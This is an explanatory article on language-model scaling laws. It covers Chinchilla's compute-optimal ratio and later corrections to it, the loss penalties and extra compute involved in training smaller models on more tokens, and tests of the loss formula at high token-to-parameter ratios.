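# Training language models past the compute-optimal point: scaling laws, reasons and differences between architectures

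## Compute-optimal training and what counts as overtraining

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Before training one, a developer chooses its size and how much text to train it on. With a fixed computing budget, a larger network must be trained on less text. For each budget, researchers call the combination that gives the most accurate predictions compute-optimal. Overtraining means training a smaller network than the compute-optimal one on more text. Developers usually do this on purpose because a smaller model costs less to run after training.

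### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. Each training step compares the model's probabilities for possible next tokens with the tokens that actually came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens processed in training, and M = D/N is the number of tokens per parameter.

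Language models are usually judged by their cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a text and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because text is not perfectly predictable from what came before. Losses are comparable only between models that use the same tokenizer and are tested on the same text.

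Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the whole run. Most later work uses the estimate C = 6ND from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about 4N more, for a total of 6N per token. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in its context, which is small as long as the model's internal width is well above a twelfth of the context length. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs.

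### How an isoFLOP curve locates the optimum

A compute budget of 10²¹ FLOPs is enough to train a model of 500 million parameters on 333 billion tokens, one of 3 billion parameters on 56 billion tokens, or one of 20 billion parameters on about 8 billion tokens. The loss is lowest at a size somewhere between the smallest and the largest, because the smallest model has too little capacity to make full use of its data and the largest is trained on far too few tokens to reach its potential.

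To find that point, researchers train models of different sizes at the same compute budget, giving each one D = C/(6N) tokens, and plot final loss against the logarithm of N. This produces a U-shaped isoFLOP curve. They fit a parabola to it, and the minimum gives the compute-optimal size N* and, through C = 6ND, the token count D*. They then repeat this at several budgets and fit a straight line to the minima on logarithmic axes, which gives two power laws, N* ∝ C^a and D* ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1. Developers can use these to extrapolate to budgets too large for trial and error.

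The exponent a determines how the optimal ratio M* = D*/N* changes with the compute budget. If a is 0.5, model size and the amount of training text grow at the same rate, so M* stays constant. If a is larger than 0.5, M* falls as the budget grows, so the best models need fewer tokens per parameter.

### The first scaling laws and Chinchilla's correction

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, a group based mainly at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that a was large, with N* ∝ C^0.73 and D* ∝ C^0.27. With those exponents, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers accordingly built very large models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and also trained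 on 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) revised this advice. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the optimum in three ways. First, they trained each model size with four different run lengths and found the size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they drew isoFLOP curves, which plot loss against model size for a fixed amount of compute, at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Third, they fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs. They estimated that the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power a, with a equal to 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

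For Gopher's budget, these fits pointed to a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained one at the top of that range, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher and was a quarter of the size, yet it beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb. The comparison is stronger evidence for training smaller models on more tokens than for that exact ratio. It rests on two large runs, which also differed in optimiser and slightly in tokenizer, and Gopher, at about one token per parameter, was so far from the optimum that a model trained on 10 or 40 tokens per parameter might well have beaten it too.

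Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the two studies disagreed so much because of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter adjustment, and developers normally lower it over the course of a run. The earlier study had used one long schedule for every run, so its shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using over 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the earlier study's result and then corrected one thing at a time. The figures below are for RefinedWeb, a set of web text.

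| Set-up | Exponent a | Optimal tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Original method reproduced | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The starting value is about 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had before adjusting for batch size to reach 0.73. Three faults account for nearly all of the gap. First, the old compute count ignored the final layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities. This understated compute by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Second, the warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the optimal training run for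 the small ones. Small models had to train past their optimum to finish it, which made text look relatively more valuable at low compute budgets than at high ones. Third, the batch size (the amount of text processed per adjustment) was so large that small models made only a few hundred adjustments.

Learning-rate decay, the explanation proposed in 2022, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the runs that matched Chinchilla's law most closely used no decay. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still attributes the gap to training runs that had not converged, but the experiments of Porian and colleagues make that explanation unlikely. Porian and colleagues used small models themselves, and they argue that the effects of all three faults shrink as models grow, so the faults matter mostly because researchers extrapolate from small runs.

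### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has become the common language for this subject:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is and however long it trains. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the loss added by training on only D tokens.

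The published coefficients were wrong. They implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs by reading positions and colours from a figure in the original paper, then refitted the formula.

| Coefficient | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) | Standard error of corrected fit |
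|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Two mistakes caused the bad fit. The fitting program averaged errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before reaching the best values, as the original team confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone shifts the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected fit gives a = 0.513 and an optimum near 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The large errors on A and B are less worrying than they look, because each coefficient tends to move with its exponent.

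Substituting D = C/6N into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the optimum, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this optimum, a small percentage increase in parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as the same percentage increase in tokens. For Chinchilla, the corrected coefficients give a parameter term of 0.081 nats and a data term of 0.075. Multiplied by their exponents, these become 0.0283 and 0.0275, which are nearly equal. Solving for the exact optimum at Chinchilla's compute budget gives 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter.

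Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model dimensions printed beside them. They refitted the formula using three ways of counting parameters, and the optimum stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter each time.

### Why 20 tokens per parameter is not a constant

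The results above come from one set of models trained on one mixture of data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a separate isoFLOP study that Meta's researchers ran when planning their largest Llama 3 model. They used models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters and budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs. Extrapolated to the planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. The optimal number of tokens grew as compute to the power of about 0.53, so the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters should rise slowly with compute. The researchers chose 405 billion parameters, noting that the isoFLOP curves become flatter around the minimum at higher budgets and that small departures from the optimum should therefore matter little.

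The figure of 41 tokens per parameter may be too high. It relies on parabola fits and on extrapolating a line over a 3,800-fold increase in compute. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that an isoFLOP curve is only roughly a parabola, and that the fitted minimum shifts when the tested model sizes span too wide a range or are not centered on the true minimum. They extracted Meta's data points from the published plot and fitted the full loss formula to them. Compared with that fit, the parabola method overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60%. At a fixed budget, 1.6 times too many tokens also means a model 1.6 times too small, so the ratio comes out about 2.6 times too high. That would put Llama 3's optimum closer to 16 than 41. The corrected Chinchilla formula, extrapolated to the same budget, gives between 16 and 17, though part of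 that agreement may be luck, since the two projects used different data and tokenizers.

Other measurements of the ratio also vary. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of web text, with no trend as compute rises. The survey *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* discusses earlier disagreements over the ratio and notes that studies use different equations, training set-ups and fitting methods, any of which can change the result. Data quality probably matters too. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study by DeepSeek in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text.

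The formula for the optimal ratio makes such scatter plausible. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes both exponents to be one third, which reduces the ratio to (B/A)³. A 10% increase in B relative to A, which a different data filter might cause, then raises the optimum by about a third. The amount of text in a token also varies. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token and Llama 2's averages 3.17, so 20 tokens per parameter means 79 characters in one case and 63 in the other. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures the optimum in bytes per parameter for this reason.

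It is less clear whether the ratio also changes with scale. It rises in Llama 3's fit, but *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested several architectural variants and found no statistically significant drift in any of them. On balance, the evidence suggests that the ratio is roughly constant with scale for a given recipe but differs between recipes, mostly between about 10 and 40.

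### What counts as overtraining

A model is overtrained if its tokens per parameter, M, exceed M*, the compute-optimal ratio for the same recipe at the model's own training budget. Equivalently, it is smaller than N*, the compute-optimal size for that budget, by a factor s, called the size offset. With compute fixed, it trains on s times as many tokens as the compute-optimal number, D*, so M = M* × s². For example, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size at Chinchilla's budget would have 17.5 billion parameters, 5.6 trillion tokens and a ratio of 320, sixteen times the usual 20. Overtraining therefore looks more extreme when measured by ratio than by size.

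Whether a model counts as overtrained depends on M*, which is uncertain. A model trained on 320 tokens per parameter is clearly overtrained. Llama 3's planned ratio of 41 is optimal by Meta's own fit, but overtrained by a size offset of about 1.6 if the true optimum is 16. Nor does "overtrained" mean that a model is bad. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Extra tokens still lower an overtrained model's loss, but by less than a larger model would have achieved with the same compute.

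Overtraining differs from overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues measured overfitting as how much higher a model's loss on unseen text is than it would be with unlimited data. Overfitting increases with the number of parameters and decreases with the amount of distinct text, so overtraining on fresh text reduces it. Kaplan's team estimated that a model with one billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens to keep overfitting within the variation between training runs.

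Overtraining is also separate from repeating data. A developer with enough text can overtrain a model heavily in less than one epoch (one pass through the training set), while a compute-optimal run on a small corpus may need several. D counts every token processed, so training on one trillion tokens four times gives the same C and M as training on four trillion once, although the loss may differ. Hoffmann and colleagues trained for less than one epoch in all their runs, and their formula has no term for repetition.

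A model can be overtrained without having converged, which means reaching the point where more text would no longer help. In the formula, convergence is the limit where the data term vanishes and the loss is E + A/N^α. Compute-optimal models stop well short of this limit. Their loss is about 10% above the converged loss in the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, and about 4% (0.075 nats) above it for Chinchilla under the corrected coefficients. The 17.5-billion-parameter model would still be 0.045 nats above its converged loss after its 5.6 trillion tokens.

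## The loss penalty for a model smaller than optimal

At a fixed training budget, any model smaller than the compute-optimal one ends with a higher loss. The difference is the loss penalty, which follows from the loss formula.

### Deriving the penalty

Let P be the parameter term of the compute-optimal model, A/N*^α, and let Q be its data term, B/D*^β. The condition for the optimum then becomes αP = βQ. A model s times smaller has N*/s parameters and, with the same compute, trains on s times D* tokens. Its parameter term rises to P·s^α and its data term falls to Q·s^−β, so the penalty is

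ΔL = P(s^α − 1) + Q(s^−β − 1)

The first part is the loss added by having fewer parameters. The second part is the loss removed by the extra text, so it is negative.

For small offsets the formula has a simpler form. With x = ln s, s^α is approximately 1 + αx + ½α²x², and s^−β is approximately 1 − βx + ½β²x². The terms in x add up to (αP − βQ)x, which is zero at the optimum. The terms in x² add up to ½(α²P + β²Q)x², and replacing βQ with αP gives

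ΔL ≈ ½·αP(α + β)(ln s)²

This is why the isoFLOP curve is flat near its minimum. A small cut in model size raises the parameter term by about as much as the extra tokens lower the data term, so only the much smaller squared term remains. Larger cuts add more loss than the extra tokens remove, because the parameter term keeps growing as a power of s while the extra tokens can remove at most Q, the whole data term.

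Czech and colleagues point out that the full curve is symmetric on a logarithmic size axis only when α = β. In most fits to text, β is larger than α, so the curve is slightly steeper for models that are too large.

### The penalty at Chinchilla's budget

Hoffmann and colleagues put the budget that Gopher and Chinchilla shared at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, slightly below the 6ND estimate for Chinchilla. For that budget, the corrected coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues give an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. At this optimum, P is 0.0806 nats, Q is 0.0766 nats, and the total loss is 1.974 nats. The quadratic approximation reduces to almost exactly 0.01 × (ln s)² nats.

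| Size offset s | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Penalty (nats) | Quadratic approximation (nats) | Compute an optimal model needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72B | 1.33T | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 36B | 2.7T | 74 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 84% |
| 4 | 18B | 5.3T | 294 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 52% |
| 10 | 7.2B | 13T | 1,840 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 18% |
| 20 | 3.6B | 27T | 7,360 | 0.097 | 0.090 | 7% |

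Halving the model from its optimal size raises the loss by 0.005 nats. A second halving adds another 0.015, and a third adds 0.025. These penalties still look small. A model four times too small gives the correct token about 2% less probability on average than the optimal model, and a model ten times too small gives it about 5% less.

The same penalties look much larger in the last column because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in budget. For compute-optimal models, the loss above the irreducible loss falls as C^−0.178, where 0.178 is αβ/(α + β). A model with a quarter of the optimal size therefore reaches the loss that an optimal model would reach with about half the compute.

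Czech and colleagues use this conversion to estimate how much compute planning mistakes waste. They calculate the waste as the actual budget minus the smaller budget that would have reached the same loss with the best allocation. For Llama 3, they estimate that the parabola method chose a model about 1.6 times too small, which would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. The corrected Chinchilla coefficients give 7.5% for the same error in model size.

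Gopher was 3.9 times larger than optimal. The formula gives a penalty of 0.019 nats for this, about the same as for a model four times too small. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, which suggests that a penalty of this size matters in practice. However, the two models used different optimisers, and this may account for part of the gap.

The penalty in nats for a given offset shrinks as budgets grow, because P and Q both fall as C^−0.178. Ten times the compute cuts it by about a third. This explains why Meta's researchers saw flatter isoFLOP curves at higher budgets when they planned Llama 3. Despite the flatter curves, a given offset wastes the same share of compute at every budget, because that share depends only on s and the two exponents.

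Direct measurements in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) agree with the general pattern. The paper describes a family of models trained on a mixture of audio and text, most of them well past the optimum. The researchers extrapolated the compute-optimal frontier from seven smaller compute budgets. Every model had a higher loss than the frontier at the same compute, and the smaller, more overtrained models were further above it. The most overtrained model had 135 million parameters and trained on 940 times its compute-optimal number of tokens.

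*Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a far higher penalty for language models than the formula gives, using other groups' published runs. In one set of overtrained models, doubling the optimal number of tokens per parameter at fixed compute raised the largest model's loss by about 4%. The same doubling raised the loss by less than 0.5% in the image generators that the paper studies.

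Doubling the ratio makes the model only 1.41 times smaller. For that change, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss penalty of 0.06% at Chinchilla's budget and about 0.3% at the much smaller budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A model would have to be about 15 times smaller than optimal to reach a 4% penalty at Chinchilla's budget. The 4% figure comes from interpolating between the final losses of runs that another group had designed for a different purpose, and it is hard to reconcile with the shallow isoFLOP curves that Hoffmann's and Meta's researchers measured directly. Interpolation error seems the more likely explanation, but settling it would require a dedicated isoFLOP experiment on the same models.

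### Matching the optimal loss

A developer who wants a small model may prefer to use more training compute to keep the loss the same. Harm de Vries gave the first well-known account of this trade-off in *Go smol or go home* (2023). He asked how many more tokens a model needs to reach the same loss with only a fraction of the optimal number of parameters.

Suppose that the smaller model has N*/k parameters and trains on d times D* tokens. The two losses are equal when P·k^α + Q·d^−β = P + Q. Since P/Q = β/α at the optimum, solving for d gives

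d = [1 − (β/α)(k^α − 1)]^(−1/β)

Training compute rises by a factor of d/k. Neither P nor Q appears in the answer, so the trade-off is the same at every budget, as de Vries noted. The table below uses the corrected coefficients and starts from the optimal model for Chinchilla's budget.

| Share of optimal size | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens relative to optimum | Compute relative to optimum |
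|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72B | 1.33T | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 54B | 1.8T | 34 | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 1/2 | 36B | 3.3T | 93 | 2.5 | 1.26 |
| 1/3 | 24B | 8.3T | 347 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 1/4 | 18B | 24T | 1,310 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 1/5 | 14B | 94T | 6,480 | 70 | 14 |
| 1/6 | 12B | 950T | 79,000 | 710 | 120 |

Removing the first quarter of the parameters adds almost no training compute to reach the same loss, and removing half adds about a quarter. Below half the optimal size, the extra compute rises steeply. Going from a third of the optimal size to a quarter saves 6 billion parameters but more than doubles the training compute and takes 15 trillion more tokens.

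The size offset s differs from the factor k because it compares a model with the optimum for its own budget, and that optimum grows when the model trains with extra compute. The half-size model in the table uses 1.26 times the compute, so it is 2.25 times smaller than the optimum for that budget. The quarter-size model is 8.6 times smaller than its optimum.

Tokens per parameter and total tokens are also easy to confuse. The blog Educating Silicon recalculated de Vries's table after the correction to the coefficients and applied it to Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. The post applied that tenfold ratio to the column for total tokens and concluded that the model had about 27% of the optimal size, at three times the compute. In the table above, total tokens rise tenfold only when tokens per parameter rise more than thirtyfold. A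 tenfold rise in tokens per parameter corresponds to about 40% of the optimal size and 1.6 times the compute. By this reckoning, Llama 3 70B should match a compute-optimal model of about 175 billion parameters, rather than the 260 billion in the post.

*Power Lines* (2025) reports experiments in which models of very different sizes all reach a loss of 2.6. They range from a 150-million-parameter model trained on 600 tokens per parameter to a 2.1-billion-parameter model trained on two tokens per parameter. The smaller model needs 21 times as much text but only about 1.5 times the compute. The gap in compute is narrow partly because the larger model is also far from optimal, with too little text for its size.

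### De Vries's critical model size

In 2023, before the correction, De Vries used the original Chinchilla coefficients with slightly adjusted exponents. The resulting overheads are lower than those above.

| Share of optimal size | Extra compute, de Vries | Extra compute, corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 100% | 161% |
| 25% | 188% | 347% |

De Vries used this curve to propose a critical model size, the smallest model that can in practice reach a given loss. It is about 30% of the optimal size, where training requires twice as much compute as at the optimum. De Vries described it as a region of diminishing returns rather than a hard threshold. For developers who did not need the smallest possible model, de Vries suggested 40 to 60% of the optimal size, which requires 10 to 42% more compute. With the corrected coefficients, the required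 compute doubles at about 34% of the optimal size.

The post's main purpose was to show that existing small models could be trained for longer. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model trained on one trillion tokens, was about 57% of the optimal size and had a compute overhead of roughly 13%. SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model for writing code, was about 46% of the optimal size and had an overhead of roughly 28%. Both were still well above the critical size.

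De Vries acknowledged that a similar plot had appeared in the original 2020 scaling-law paper, which showed that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size could reach the same loss with at most 20% more compute. De Vries turned this observation into a recommendation based on how much the model will be used. A developer who never runs the model should train the optimal size, while one who will run it constantly should accept a large compute overhead.

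The post also listed three reservations. Hoffmann and colleagues had not fitted their formula to small models trained for very long. Two models with the same loss may not have the same abilities. A small model may also be harder to spread efficiently across a large cluster, which would make the overhead in time or money larger than the overhead in FLOPs.

### The size floor

The formula also contains a hard limit, below de Vries's critical size. The most that extra data can do is remove the data term, so a smaller model can match the optimum only if its parameter term, P·k^α, is less than P + Q. Since Q = αP/β, the limit is

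k = (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

With the corrected exponents, this factor is 6.8. At Chinchilla's budget, a model with fewer than about 10.6 billion parameters could not match the loss of the optimal 72-billion-parameter model, however much text it was trained on. The limit is easiest to see when the exponents are equal, because P and Q are then equal too. Unlimited text would remove the data term, so the model could shrink until the parameter term doubled without raising the loss.

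The floor applies to a particular target loss. A model smaller than the floor still improves with more text, and it can match the loss of the optimal model for a smaller budget. The floor also does not limit the size offset s. At a fixed budget, a developer who accepts the loss penalty can train a model 20 times smaller than optimal, as in the first table.

How low the floor lies depends heavily on the exponents. The following table applies the formulas above to several published fits.

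| Fit | α | β | Compute to match at half size | Compute to match at quarter size | Floor (times smaller than N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.21 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.26 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Chinchilla, refit by Czech and colleagues | 0.351 | 0.459 | 1.32 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| FineWeb | 0.300 | 0.427 | 1.27 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.362 | 0.459 | 1.33 | 11.4 | 5.0 |
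| *Power Lines* | 0.313 | 0.282 | 1.20 | 2.7 | 10.9 |

The two FineWeb rows come from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), which fitted the formula to 60 runs on a large collection of web text and 53 runs on a more heavily filtered version of it. Czech and colleagues refitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10²¹ FLOPs. When they fitted the same runs in other ways, the floor came out as high as 6.1.

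The extra compute needed to train a half-size model to the same loss barely changes from one fit to another. Near the optimum, this overhead is approximately ½(α + β)(ln k)², so it depends only on the sum of the exponents, which varies little. A quarter-size model needs from 2.7 to 11.4 times the optimal compute, because some fits place it much closer than others to the floor, the size below which no amount of text can bring a model to that loss. When β is larger relative to α, the data term makes up less of the loss at the optimum, so extra text can reduce the loss by less and the floor is closer to the optimal size.

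Sampling error explains only part of this spread. Changing the corrected β by its standard error of 0.02 in either direction moves the floor to 6.3 or 7.4. The choice of runs, fitting method and training text matters more. A developer can therefore plan a half-size model with almost any of these fits, but would need a fit to their own data and recipe before committing to a quarter-size one.

The predictions lose practical meaning close to the floor. For a model at 15% of the optimal size, the coefficients used here give about 10,000 times the optimal compute, while Educating Silicon calculated almost 600,000 times using slightly different corrected coefficients. These extremes are also far outside the range of the training runs used to fit most scaling laws. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) warns that fitted formulas may overestimate the gains from very long training. If they do, matching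 the optimal loss with a small model would take more compute than the tables show.

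## Whether the loss formula holds at high token-to-parameter ratios

The penalties above depend on the loss formula holding much further from the optimum than Hoffmann and colleagues tested it. Later experiments suggest that the formula predicts the loss of overtrained models to within a few percent, but that it probably underestimates how much their small size increases that loss.

### Predictions up to 640 tokens per parameter

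Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues tested the formula directly in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They trained 104 transformers, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). They trained models of four small sizes, up to 411 million parameters, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter wherever a collection had enough text to avoid repetition. They trained the 1.4-billion-parameter models at a ratio of 20 and at the highest ratio each collection allowed, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models only at 20. They chose the model shapes, batch sizes and warmup lengths by searching 435 configurations at 20 tokens per parameter, and did not retune them for other ratios.

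They then fitted the formula, with α and β set equal, to only five runs. Four were the small models at 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth was the 11-million-parameter model at 320. The team used this fit to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama, or 640 tokens per parameter. That run took about 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined, which used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The predictions for this model and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter were both within 0.7% of the measured loss.

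An error of 0.7% is about 0.018 nats. With the same compute, a developer could have trained a 7.9-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, which would have lowered the loss by about 0.11 nats according to the fitted formula. That difference is the penalty for training past the compute-optimal point, and the prediction error is about a sixth of it. The test therefore confirms the rough size of the penalty, but a formula with a somewhat different penalty could have passed too.

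The formula did worse in other tests:

- The 0.7% figure comes from a C4 test set. On RedPajama's own test set, the prediction for the same model was off by 15.4%, and the model did better than predicted. Gadre and colleagues suspect that long training exposes a model to near-duplicates of the test text.
- Predictions for models trained on C4, which is filtered for English, were often poor on programming code. On German text the error never exceeded 7.6%.
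- Runs at 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend, perhaps because the settings did not suit such short training.
- The fits put the optimum at 3 to 7 tokens per parameter, whereas in the actual runs, ratios from 10 to 80 all came close to the lowest loss for their compute.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers usually care more about benchmark scores than about loss, so Gadre and colleagues also related the two. They averaged the error rate over 17 tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. For models trained on RedPajama, the average error rate followed

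error rate = 0.857 − 2.21 × exp(−0.715 × L)

They chained the two fits to predict each model's average error rate. The predictions were within 0.05% of the actual value for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and within 3.6% for the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model. The accuracy of the first prediction was partly luck, since it was off by 10.64% when they left one 1.4-billion-parameter run out of the second fit. Predictions for individual tasks were much less reliable, with errors of up to 82%.

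According to the equation, the overtrained model's loss, which is 0.11 nats higher than the 7.9-billion-parameter model's, corresponds to an average benchmark error rate of about 50% instead of 47%. The 3.6% prediction error amounts to nearly two percentage points, so these fits can predict an overtrained model's average score fairly well, but not precisely how much overtraining lowered it.

### Why loss curves at different ratios are parallel

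Gadre and colleagues also plotted loss against training compute for each ratio, after subtracting the irreducible loss E. On logarithmic axes, the points for each ratio fell on a straight line, and the lines for ratios from 20 to 640 were roughly parallel. This pattern follows from the formula. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, a model has N = √(C/6M) parameters and D = √(CM/6) tokens. Substituting these gives

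L = E + A(6M/C)^(α/2) + B(6/(CM))^(β/2)

If α = β, both terms contain the same power of C, which can be factored out:

L − E = [A(6M)^(α/2) + B(6/M)^(α/2)] × C^(−α/2)

The expression in brackets depends only on the ratio M, so M sets the height of each line and α/2 sets the slope of all of them. Overtrained models therefore improve with compute at the same proportional rate as compute-optimal ones, but their loss at the same compute is higher by the vertical distance between the lines.

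When α and β differ, the slope at a fixed ratio is an average of α/2 and β/2, weighted by how much each term contributes to the reducible loss (the part above E). At high ratios the data term contributes little, so the slope drifts towards α/2. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, α/2 is 0.174 and β/2 is 0.183, a difference too small to see in most experiments. In the FineWeb-Edu fit they are 0.181 and 0.230, so the drift could be visible.

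Gadre and colleagues note that the exponent stays constant even when α and β differ, but their derivation keeps the token-to-parameter ratio at a fixed multiple of M*, which changes with compute. The lines are then exactly parallel, with slope αβ/(α + β), but the ratio changes along each line.

### Reports of "sub-scaling"

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, argue that improvement slows in overtrained models. They studied more than 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters and fitted loss as a simple power of compute. The exponent fell as the ratio rose to about 50 tokens per parameter, then settled around 0.052 for ratios up to 1,700.

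Much of this fall would appear even if the original formula were exactly right, because the fitted power law has no term for the irreducible loss, E. Without E, the measured exponent is the true slope multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, and that share shrinks as a model of a given size trains on more text. For a 400-million-parameter model, the corrected Chinchilla coefficients give an apparent exponent of 0.075 at 5 tokens per parameter, 0.056 at 50 and 0.043 at 1,700. The real measurements level off more sharply, but a falling exponent of this kind is poor evidence that scaling has broken down.

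Chen and colleagues' other evidence is harder to dismiss. Curves fitted to the first 5 billion tokens of training predicted lower losses than the models later reached, especially for the larger models. They attribute this to redundant text as well as overtraining. They measure redundancy by how densely similar documents cluster, and found that models improved more slowly on denser data. Their proposed law multiplies the parameter and data terms by correction factors that grow with the number of training tokens, which raises the predicted loss of heavily overtrained models and so the predicted penalty for overtraining. However, the theory behind the correction is flawed because its equation for redundant data, as written, makes performance fall as examples are added, when it should still rise but more slowly.

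### Evidence that model size and data interact

A more serious problem is that the formula adds the parameter and data terms. Doubling the training text therefore lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Several groups have relaxed this assumption by raising the sum to a power γ:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

With γ = 1 this is the original, additive formula. With γ below 1, extra text helps large models more than small ones.

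In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used this version to predict the losses of models trained without distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They fitted it to 73 runs and found γ = 0.45. In a footnote, they report that it fitted and extrapolated significantly better than versions with fewer free exponents, but they give no error figures. They suggest that the improvement might come from μP, the method they used to carry a learning rate over from small models to large ones.

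Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, directly tested the interaction between model size and the amount of training text. They used 404 published runs and 134 of their own, called SK-Grid, which reach more than 2,000 tokens per parameter. They first estimated, without assuming any formula, how the benefit of extra text changes with model size. Under an additive formula the benefit would be the same at every size, but it mostly grew with size. They then fitted the law above and found γ between 0.31 and 0.45.

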